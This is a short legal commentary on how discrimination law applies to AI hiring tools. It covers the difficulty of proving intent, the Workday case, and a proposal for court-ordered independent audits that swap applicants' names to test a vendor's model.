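The main discrimination statutes in the US and Europe don't distinguish between a recruiter's decision and a model's. An employer can't escape liability for an unlawful rejection just because software produced it, and a disparate impact claim has the same stages either way. Most of the differences between the two kinds of case come from how courts apply these rules.

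The largest obstacle is proving intent, and it arises mainly in American law. A recruiter who marks down Black applicants without realising it can at least be questioned, and a jury may infer a motive from her answers. The applicant screened by the model has far better evidence that her name changed the outcome, but possibly no defendant who intended it to. It would be strange for her to lose with better evidence, but under current law she could.

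An appeals court could settle whether an applicant was rejected "because of" her race if the employer did not know that the model's result depended on her name. The plaintiff would need the exact model and instructions used to reject her, and repeated runs showing that changing the name changed the result. The plaintiffs in the Workday case have not reached that stage. A court could help by ordering a vendor to let an independent expert run its model on stored applications, with the names changed, and report the results to both sides. The vendor would not have to disclose its privileged tests or its code.
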